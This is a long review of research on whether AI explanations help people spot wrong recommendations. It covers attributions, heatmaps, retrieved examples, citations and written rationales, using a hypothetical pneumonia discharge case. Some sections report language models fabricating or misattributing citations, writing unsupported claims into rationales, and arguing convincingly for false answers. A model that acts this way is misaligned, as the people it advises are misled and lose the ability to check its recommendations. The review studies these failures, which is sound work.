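1. The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the question is about.
2. The possible models include ones that behave in any given way within that range and follow a simple function, made of two linear pieces, outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

Under these conditions, someone who has only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than random guessing when she tries to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as a rising risk and a falling one. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the worst-case probability of ruling it out when the model doesn't. Specificity can be at most 1 − sensitivity, a limit that a coin toss reaches with 0.5 for both.

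The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in a model whose only input is the patient's urea level. The Shapley value is then the model's output for this patient minus its average output. If both outputs are 20, the Shapley value is zero, whether the risk curve is flat, rising steeply or falling at this patient's urea level. The doctor therefore can't tell from the Shapley value how a slightly higher urea level would change the predicted risk. More generally, changing a model's outputs for very different patients can change this patient's Shapley value, even if the outputs for similar patients stay the same.

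This worst-case result shows that the scores fail for some possible models, but not that they fail for every network trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training 10 networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME, SmoothGrad and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images, where each feature was a single pixel.

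The paper's remedy is to test the model directly by changing the input and running it again. This provably works if there is a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes, although it may take many runs. The paper estimates that checking whether a model is sensitive to small changes in 10 pixels takes about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

A doctor who wants to check one input may need to rerun the model only once. He could replace the outdated respiratory rate of 18 with 26 and see whether the predicted risk of 11% changes. This seems more useful than a bar showing that 18 lowered the risk, because it corrects the recommendation as well as testing it. He still has to count the patient's breaths first, and the new prediction could be wrong for other reasons.

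### Heatmaps and radiologists' marks

With medical images, the usual hope is that a doctor can see whether the model focused on the relevant part of the image. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, a heatmap might show that a model focuses on the same areas as a physician, or on irrelevant spots. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested how well the maps locate disease. According to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, they compared seven methods with radiologists on 10 common findings, and all seven did worse. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complex shapes.

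A badly placed heatmap has at least two possible causes. The model may have relied on something other than the disease, in which case the map is a useful warning. Or the model may have used the right evidence and the map may have misrepresented it, which is quite likely for a small nodule on a coarse grid. The doctor can't tell these apart by looking at the map. (Researchers have other tests of whether a map matches the model, such as deleting the highlighted parts or randomising the network's weights.)

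Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located disease better when the model was more confident. A misplaced map may therefore indicate low confidence, but a confidence score would show this more directly.

Some later evaluations look more favourable. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from a chest X-ray model, all for correct predictions, and judged that 95 at least partly matched the expected area. Because the review included no wrong predictions, it could not show whether the maps look different when the model is wrong. The clinicians also noticed that nine maps highlighted irrelevant marks or other artefacts. A doctor who rejected every recommendation with such a map would have rejected nine correct ones.

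*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. They always read the scans without heatmaps first, so some of the improvement may have come from reading them twice.

### When an attribution does expose an error

Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known experiment shows what attributions can do in favourable conditions. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to call an animal a wolf if the background was snowy. They then showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. These included a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf and a wolf without snow that it had labelled a husky.

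At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME highlighted the parts of each photograph that mattered to the classification, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered before and after, so some may have worked it out from a second look at the photographs, but the change is large. It takes no expertise to recognise snow or to know that it doesn't make a dog a wolf.

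People with no training in machine learning can also use attributions in this way. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right 94% of the time on held-out messages, but it relied on words including "Posting", which appeared in the headers of many atheist messages. Its accuracy was only 57% on ordinary websites about religion. A second version, trained after the team removed many of the unhelpful words, scored lower on the held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69%). Most online workers who compared explanations from the two correctly chose the second, whereas someone who looked only at the held-out scores would have chosen the first.

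In both experiments, though, people judged the classifier as a whole and had several examples to compare. Knowing that a classifier relies on snow does not show whether a particular animal is a husky, since many wolves do stand in snow. It does give the recipient a good reason to ignore the recommendation and look at the animal.

### Looking for a cue that nobody has mentioned

The snow was in plain view and the students knew about this kind of problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when people don't know what to look for. They inserted misleading cues into training images. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to estimate bone age from the tag.

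When an X-ray contained the tag, the attribution maps highlighted it, but they also tended to highlight it for networks that did not use it. On X-rays without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that the network had learned to rely on it. A subtler cue, a blurred background, was hard to detect under any conditions.

This is a serious problem for reviewing individual cases, because the recipient sees the map for only one patient. If that patient's image has no tag, the recipient gets no warning, and if it does have a tag, the highlighting may be a false alarm.

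Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely not fit for use) to 5 (definitely fit). Participants who saw only predictions gave the classifier with a misleading cue a median rating of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, and gave a sound classifier a median of 4. The maps evidently made people more cautious, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. Warning participants about possible misleading cues did not lower the median rating with SmoothGrad further. The only group to reject the bad classifier, with a median of 2, had received this warning and used a different method, which measures how much the output depends on a concept that someone has named beforehand.

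*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal cues nobody knew about. It measures how much information an explanation method provides about a cue, but not whether a busy person would notice it.

### Highlights compared with a confidence score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) asked people to make decisions, rather than to judge models as the wolf and dog-breed studies did. It points out that earlier studies had mostly used models that were much more accurate than people. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with the model's help, while the model alone scored 87.0%. When the model is that much more accurate, an explanation can improve decisions just by making people follow the model more often, even if it reveals none of the model's errors.

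Bansal and colleagues therefore chose beer and book reviews that a classifier labeled correctly 84% of the time, about as often as people did. Online workers judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative. Everyone with AI help saw the classifier's answer and its confidence, and some also saw LIME highlights of the most influential words. Each group had about 100 people.

| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
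|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Classifier alone | 84% |
| People with answer and confidence | 89% |
| People with answer, confidence and highlights | 88% |

People working with the classifier were more accurate than either alone, but the highlights did not improve their accuracy further. For the beer reviews, highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. For the book reviews, highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the classifier was wrong. Most people could already spot those mistakes on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that spotting them may have taught people to rely less on the classifier. The results for wrong answers come from only eight reviews in each set, so the difference between beer and books could easily be due to which reviews were sampled.

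The team also tried highlighting the words that supported the opposite answer whenever the classifier was unsure. People then agreed with it less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A reader who doubts the classifier still has to judge the review correctly.

The classifier is several years old, so its accuracy doesn't show what current models can do. The more lasting finding is that highlights can make people more likely to agree with a wrong answer, even on a task as easy as reading a beer review. Professionals may respond differently from online workers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studies highlights and text explanations in the more specialised task of judging how effective a tutor's feedback is. It cites earlier work in which non-experts, who are less able to judge whether an answer is correct, were more likely to over-rely on AI.

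### Seeing the whole formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed people the model itself, which removed the approximation in attributions as a possible cause of disappointing results like these. The model was a linear formula for the prices of New York apartments. In its simplest version, it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, so people who saw the weights had most of what an attribution would have given them.

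In the first experiment, 1,250 online participants estimated apartment prices. Some saw the model's formula and predictions, some saw only the predictions, and others had no model. Near the end, they priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was much too high. The formula made the reason fairly obvious, because it added an implausible $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. Yet people who had seen the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who hadn't. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how closely people followed the model. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave similar results.

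Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the harmful effect of showing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, the effect returned, except among those who had received a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message, which directed attention to the apartment without explaining how the model worked, also improved people's estimates.

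The participants who saw a two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but they were no better than the others at catching its mistakes. This limits what we can conclude from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which varies how correct an attribution is and tests whether people can then predict the model's output on artificial time series. Such an experiment can show whether more correct attributions improve people's understanding of a model, but not whether people then reject more wrong recommendations.

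*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of evaluating its content. It cites a study in which people dealt best with a model's wrong predictions when using the displays they liked and trusted least. It recommends making users answer a question, such as why a recommendation might be wrong, before they can accept the recommendation. On the ward, that question might have sent the doctor to the bedside sooner than a chart of the model's inputs would have, because the best reason to doubt the recommendation was not among those inputs.

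## Do retrieved examples and cited sources expose wrong recommendations?

Retrieved examples show how past patients fared, unlike a feature attribution, which software computes from the model and one patient's record. In the hypothetical display on the ward, the doctor sees five earlier pneumonia patients, four of whom went home on the second day and stayed well. The model chose which patients to show him but did not affect their outcomes.

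Five outcomes are still weak evidence. Suppose only the fifth patient deteriorated. If patients like these have an 11% risk of deteriorating, the probability that exactly one in five deteriorates is 5 × 0.11 × 0.89⁴, or about 35%. If their risk is 30%, it is 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 36%. The doctor would be about equally likely to see this result whether the true risk was the software's estimate of 11% or nearly three times that. Fifty cases would distinguish the two risks much better. The doctor wouldn't have time to read them all, but the software could report how many of the 50 patients deteriorated.

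### Three ways to choose the examples

The simplest method is to show the nearest neighbours. A network turns each case into a list of numbers before producing its output. For example, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, reduces a photograph to 2,048 numbers. Software can store these lists for all the training cases, measure how far each is from the list for the present case, and show the closest cases.

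The neighbours can also determine the prediction. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) reports a test of a bird classifier that finds the 20 closest training photographs and outputs the most common species among them. It was right about 85.5% of the time, compared with 85.8% for an ordinary network that used the same features. The neighbours are a faithful explanation of this kind of classifier's prediction in an important respect, because the prediction depends on them.

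Influence functions look for the training cases that most affected the output. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would have differed if a particular case had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without each case in turn would take far too long, so they estimate the effect with

influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

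where z is a training case, t is the present case and L is the model's error on a case. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the error on z changes with each weight, and so how strongly z pulls on the weights. H describes how the slope of the average training error changes as the weights change, and its inverse accounts for how much the other cases resist the pull. Finally, ∇L(t) converts the shift in the weights into a change in the error on t. Dividing the influence by −n, where n is the number of training cases, gives the approximate change in that error from removing z.

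One can check the method by hand on a very simple model. Suppose the model gives every patient the same risk, the average outcome of 100 past patients. If 11 of them deteriorated, the output is 11%. Without one of those 11, it would be 10/99, a fall of 0.90 percentage points. With half the squared error as L, the method estimates the change as (0.11 − 1)/100, a fall of 0.89 points.

The derivation assumes that training found the weights with the lowest possible error and that the error is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the weights. Neural networks generally violate these assumptions, though Koh and Liang report that the estimates remained useful for the networks they tried. An influential case also need not resemble the present one. In their test on handwritten digits, one training image of a 7 made the model less confident that another 7 was a 7. Nobody yet knows the right answer for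 a new patient, so the software can measure influence on the model's confidence in its own prediction, as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) does. The doctor might learn that the low estimate depended heavily on one old record, and might even find a mistake in it, but he would not learn what usually happens to patients like his.

Prototype networks compare parts of an image with stored parts of training images. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, describe how one of them, ProtoPNet, works. It turns an image into a grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers. It measures the distance d between each cell and each stored prototype, and converts this to a similarity score,

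s = log((d + 1)/(d + ε)),

where ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when d is zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a distance of 1 scores only 0.7. The network keeps the best score for each prototype and uses a weighted sum of these scores to choose the class. Near the end of training, it replaces every prototype with the closest patch from a real training image of the same class, so that people can see it. A user might then see that the head of the bird in front of her matches the head of a known bird.

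### Matches that people cannot see

The display does not show which features the model used to match similar cases. Two pneumonia patients might match because neither has a lactate result, while the doctor notices only that both are women in their sixties. Two X-rays might match because they came from the same machine. A doctor can confirm every resemblance he sees and still miss the one that produced the match.

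Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether ProtoPNet's similarity scores agree with people's judgments of similarity. They trained three versions on photographs of 200 bird species, then added noise too faint for people to notice. In their examples, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the test photograph before they added the noise. Afterward, it matched the bird's stomach, with a high similarity score. The network still identified the species correctly.

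In their other experiment, the team heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the species, which leaves traces that people can barely see. The networks found strong matches in compressed test photographs of those species, but the similarity scores fell sharply when the team used the uncompressed originals. The networks had evidently been using the compression as a clue, but the display showed only matching parts of birds.

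The noise experiment required deliberate tampering, which is unlikely on a ward. The compression experiment is more worrying, because a hospital could create the same problem by pooling images from several sources. People can easily see that a stomach is not a head, but Hoffmann and colleagues point out that such mistakes would be harder to notice in medical images.

The outcomes of retrieved cases can be informative even when people can't see how the cases are similar. If 18 of a patient's 20 nearest neighbours did well, and such counts have proved accurate for new patients, the doctor has good reason to take the count seriously. But the doctor would then be relying on tests of the method across many patients, not on his own comparison of the cases.

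### Do examples help people reject wrong answers?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 online participants whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Two-thirds of the labels in the pool were wrong, half of them because the team had altered the photograph to fool the network. All participants saw the label, the network's confidence and three typical photographs of the labelled class. Some also saw a heatmap, and others the photograph's three nearest neighbours from that class.

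For a wide range of objects and animals, people who saw neighbours were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and 72.4% for those who saw neither. For dog breeds, neighbours lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%, probably because people could use them only if they could see the relevant difference. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. But the neighbours of a mislabelled dog often belonged to a breed that looked almost identical.

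Much of the harm in the dog test came from the altered photographs. On ordinary dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs, people shown neighbours reached 82.9% accuracy. A rule that accepted labels above a confidence cut-off reached 81.1%, and the groups shown heatmaps or confidence alone did worse than the rule.

The 2022 bird study also tested a display that drew boxes around five pairs of matching patches in the photograph and each neighbour. About 60 people used each display, and half the labels they judged were wrong. The last two columns below assume that people would behave the same way if the labels were wrong only as often as in the full test set:

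| What people saw | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels rejected | Correct judgments at the usual error rate | Accuracy from accepting every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | 41% | 10% | 83.0% | 85.8% |
| Plain neighbours | 33% | 4% | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| Neighbours with matched patches | 53% | 14% | 80.5% | 83.3% |

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen conclude that plain neighbours tend to fool people and that matched patches help them most, which is true when the label is wrong. But across the full test set, where right labels are much more common, plain neighbours would have produced the most correct judgments, because people who saw them rarely rejected a right label. Matched patches would be better only if accepting a wrong label were considerably worse than rejecting a right one. The groups also judged different photographs, labelled by different classifiers, so some of the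 differences may not be due to the displays.

Prototype displays have also had mixed results. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. When participants saw a bird prediction with ProtoPNet's matches, they believed 73.2% of the right predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, participants believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. ProtoPNet's matches therefore helped people somewhat more to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but people still believed more than half of the wrong ones.

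In a harder task, people saw explanations for four possible species, without the names, and had to choose the correct species. When the network's prediction was right, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% with Grad-CAM. When it was wrong, their success rate with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The team did not test ProtoPNet's prototypes on wrong predictions, so it is unclear whether people would have done better with them.

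Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the matched parts looked. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between people's ratings and the network's scores was only 0.06. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale and for hiding the network's similarity scores. These objections are reasonable, but Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because people in pilot tests found the full versions overwhelming, as a busy doctor might.

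Despite their results, participants liked having explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for them to prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Examples that all agree with the prediction

In both studies of nearest neighbours, the software showed only neighbours from the predicted class. If a classifier calls a bird a flycatcher, the software shows flycatchers even if the label is wrong. The user can judge how much these examples resemble the bird, but not whether another species resembles it more. In one case from the 2022 study, all four people who saw plain neighbours accepted a wrong flycatcher label.

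If the ward software showed only neighbours who did well, the doctor would see five real, good outcomes whether the true risk was 11% or 30%, so they would not help him choose between the two estimates. He would also need to know how many close neighbours the software had left out because they deteriorated. The bird classifier's confidence score partly supplied this kind of information, because it was the share of the 20 neighbours that belonged to the predicted species.

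*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) reports that pathologists who helped to design SMILY, an image search tool at Google, looked for similar images with different diagnoses to make sure they had not missed a diagnosis. SMILY finds past tissue samples that resemble a new one and lets the pathologist change what "similar" means. She can crop the image to the part that matters, pick good matches and ask for more like them, or move a slider for a concept such as fused glands, which helps to distinguish two grades of prostate cancer.

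The slider changes the list of numbers that represents the image. Pathologists mark which sample images contain fused glands, and a simple classifier finds the direction in which the numbers for those images differ from the rest. If q is the list for the new image and v is that direction, moving the slider halfway makes the system search for images whose lists are close to q + 0.5v. About 20 marked images were enough to find a reasonable direction.

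Twelve pathologists each used SMILY for three difficult prostate images and an ordinary search tool for three others. They rated the examples from SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.7) and trusted SMILY more, but their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

The pathologists also used the tools to investigate surprising results. They cropped out the structure they suspected of misleading the search and ran it again, to find out whether the software or their own reading was at fault. This lets the recipient test why an image was matched instead of guessing. Refining the search also risks confirmation bias. Some pathologists felt reassured when it brought up more images with the diagnosis they already had in mind, which could happen even if that diagnosis was wrong.

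*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) avoided one-sided selection by showing the four closest images for each of seven diagnoses. It compared this display with others in a study of 302 people, most of them dermatologists or dermatology trainees. Seeing the network's probability for each diagnosis raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, but seeing the retrieved images did not improve it. People spent an average of 16.5 seconds per case with the images and 4.6 seconds with the probabilities. Showing an equal number of images for each diagnosis also hid which diagnosis was most common among the closest matches, so people had to work this out by eye.

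Tschandl and colleagues then made the network's probabilities favour a wrong diagnosis, and people became less accurate than they were without the network. They did not repeat this test with retrieved images, so the study can't show whether images would have helped people notice the error. They tried only one form of retrieval and point out that another might help.

### Sources that language models cite

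When a language model cites literature, a doctor can check that evidence without knowing anything about the model. He can open a published guideline, for example, whereas he usually can't investigate a past patient from a training set.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation. Software divides the source texts into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers. It does the same with the question, finds the closest passages and gives them to the language model, which uses them to write an answer. Because this method also relies on nearest neighbours, it can retrieve a passage that resembles the question but does not answer it.

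The model may also cite irrelevant passages and leave out relevant ones. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) gave two models 16 passages per question, some relevant and some not. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones. Llama 3.1 cited an average of 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant passages, and left out nearly two-thirds of the relevant ones.

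A model may cite a passage that was not the source of its statement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who found that a model's decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. An unfaithful citation matters less to the doctor than an unfaithful attribution would, because a passage that supports the claim is good evidence even if the model never used it.

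### Does the source support the claim?

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation.

How often a cited source exists depends heavily on the product. In a test on childhood surgery, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* verified all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical search product, but only 5 of 33 from ChatGPT-4o. Most of the rest mentioned guidelines too vaguely to trace, and five were fabricated. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49.3% of that model's citations had entirely correct bibliographic details, though it counted even small typing errors as mistakes.

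A cited source can be real and not support the claim. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), by Wu and colleagues, introduced an automated check called SourceCheckup. A language model writes medical questions from reference texts, and the models under test answer them with links to sources. The program then splits each answer into statements and checks whether the sources support them. Between 50% and 90% of the answers from seven models lacked full support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support. The failure rate is higher for whole answers because one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer. If each statement has a 70% chance of support, independently of the others, an answer with three statements has only a 34% chance of full support.

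Newer models still make such errors. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,649 citations of real sources in answers to unsolved biomedical research questions. The source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%, although a different AI grader put the last figure at 10.6%. Answers to unsolved questions are probably harder to support than answers to ordinary clinical ones. The audit also found no detectable link between citing a wrong paper and giving an otherwise poorly grounded answer, so a bad citation is little evidence that the claim itself is false.

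Developers can make the support for a recommendation easier to check by requiring the model to quote its source word for word. A computer can then confirm that the quotation appears in the source, and the doctor has to read only a sentence or two. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this with clinical claims. Most models did it reliably, but three small ones failed to attach an exact quotation to more than 40% of their claims.

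An exact quotation can support a claim and still not apply to the patient. If the ward software quoted the NICE guideline's advice on discharging patients with low CURB65 scores, the quotation would be accurate and would fit the woman's chart, which doesn't mention her confusion. But if the doctor read further in the guideline, he would see confusion among the criteria, which might prompt him to check her for it.

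### Do doctors open the sources?

Citations don't help a recipient who doesn't read the source. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands described checking references and said that doing so gave them a sense of security. One chose the search tool Perplexity because it provides references. But interviews do not measure how often doctors open a source, or how carefully they read it on a busy day.

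Tschandl and colleagues did record something similar in the skin cancer study. People rarely enlarged the retrieved images to look at them properly, and they did so less and less as they worked through the cases.

Citations may affect decisions even when they are misleading. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions, and advice from a system that searches the literature raised their accuracy by 11.8 percentage points. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they adopted the advice 64.3% of the time. How much they relied on the system was associated with whether they thought at least one citation supported its answer. The citations may not have caused the reliance, since physicians who already agreed with an answer may have been more inclined to see support for it. The paper warns that such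 a system can raise average accuracy while making its remaining errors harder to catch.

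## Do written rationales expose wrong recommendations?

A recipient who never opens a source can still read the reasons a language model writes alongside its answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that language models rarely answer without giving reasons. Because these are in ordinary sentences, a doctor can read them more easily than a bar chart or a page of similar patients. Whether they help the doctor notice a wrong answer depends partly on where the sentences come from.

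### How software produces a rationale

The simplest way to produce a written rationale is to copy passages from the input. If the ward software had the nurses' notes, it could highlight "slept well, ate breakfast". Developers can train such a system to pick the sentences that people marked as evidence, or a short extract that is enough for a second model to reach the right answer. The doctor can confirm that the words appear in the notes, but the software may have skipped the sentence that matters most.

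A model can also write an explanation for an answer that is given to it in the prompt along with the question. Kim and colleagues produced explanations for an experiment this way. They asked ChatGPT why the right answer to a question was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a paragraph of reasons for each.

A chain of thought is reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. The model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, so the written steps can change the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. The answer may still depend on something the steps leave out, and researchers have separate tests for that.

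Training rarely rewards a model for making every sentence of a rationale true. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, which teaches it how explanations usually read. Developers then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the language model so that the second model scores its responses highly. This rewards whatever people like, and Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people like longer and more detailed explanations. For reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, developers also reward chains that end in the right answer. A false step then doesn't lower the reward if the answer is still right, unless the developers also grade the steps.

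### Checking the statements one by one

Most sentences in a rationale describe the patient, whereas a feature attribution describes the model. The doctor can therefore check those sentences without knowing how the model reached its output. Even a sentence that played no part in the computation may be true, relevant and easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this ease of checking "legibility" and distinguishes it from explaining how the model reasoned.

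Suppose the ward software displays this rationale: "Alert and orientated, urea normal, respiratory rate below 30. CURB65 score 1, so consider discharge." The program has no data on the woman's mental state. It added "alert and orientated" because discharge letters usually contain the phrase. The doctor asks her what day it is, and she doesn't know. Her score therefore rises to two, which no longer supports discharge. The rationale was unfaithful as well as wrong, but it led the doctor to check a fact that the recommendation depended on.

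Now suppose the rationale reads: "Respiratory rate 18 on arrival, urea normal, no raised lactate on record, no serious chronic illness. Early discharge is reasonable." All four statements are true, and a program that compared them with the chart would find no errors. But the respiratory rate is out of date, the laboratory lost the lactate sample, and the rationale leaves out the patient's confusion. To reject the recommendation, the doctor has to ask what else would need to be true for her to go home safely, and looking up the four statements won't answer that.

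### Explanations compared with the passages behind them

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested whether people judge claims better with a model's explanation or with the evidence the model used. They chose 200 claims, half of them false, that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others. Each claim took at least two Wikipedia sentences to check. Eighty online workers, split evenly into five groups, judged 20 claims each.

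One group saw only the claims. Another saw the 10 most relevant paragraphs that a search program had found. A third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs, with its verdict, which was right 78% of the time. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

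The table divides the claims according to whether ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict, even for the groups that did not see it:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

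Overall, people were about equally accurate with the explanation (74%) and the paragraphs (73%), but they took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Some wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it.

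Compared with paragraphs, explanations raised people's accuracy by 8 points on claims the model got right and lowered it by 19 points on claims it got wrong. If people behaved the same way with other models, explanations would give higher average accuracy whenever 8p > 19(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, that is, when p is above about 70%. A hospital that cared only about average accuracy might therefore prefer explanations, and more strongly as the model improved. But if it relied on its doctors to catch the remaining errors, it would have good reason to prefer paragraphs, even though people who read them were right on only 54% of the claims the model got wrong. Some of the claims were probably hard for everyone because the search had missed part of the evidence.

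People who saw the paragraphs along with the explanation were not significantly better at catching wrong verdicts than people who saw only the explanation, even though they spent as long on each claim as people who saw only the paragraphs. Showing arguments for both sides helped people catch more wrong verdicts than a single explanation did, but made them less accurate when the single explanation would have been right. ChatGPT could argue well for false claims. One claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins, when he was fifth. ChatGPT's argument for the claim attributed the wrong rank to Wikipedia and misled some readers.

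When people who saw only an explanation rejected a wrong one, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). For example, ChatGPT said that a claim about a judge's places of death and burial was false, then gave facts that matched the claim. Readers can notice such contradictions without knowing the subject, but this safeguard is weaker with models that contradict themselves less often.

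### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested explanations, sources and contradictions in a larger experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta. The participants did not know that half of Theta's responses were wrong. Some responses contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, three links, or both. The links led to real, relevant pages.

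| Theta's response | People who followed a right answer | People who followed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the team had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people follow Theta more whether it was right or wrong, which repeats the main result of Si and colleagues with a newer model. Sources made people follow right answers more and wrong answers less. People's average accuracy across right and wrong answers was highest with sources alone, at about 53%.

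Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The team did not plant the contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions involved. Most people still agreed with the wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, even though noticing the contradiction about Brazil only takes comparing two numbers in the same paragraph.

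Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source, which limited the effect of the sources. When the answer they were given was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, but the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. When its first answer was wrong, people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases. The team then invited participants to ask for more information, such as a step-by-step explanation or reasons why the answer might be wrong. Participants kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. In this small sample, asking the model to explain further didn't help much, though a recipient who is unsure about a recommendation might naturally do so.

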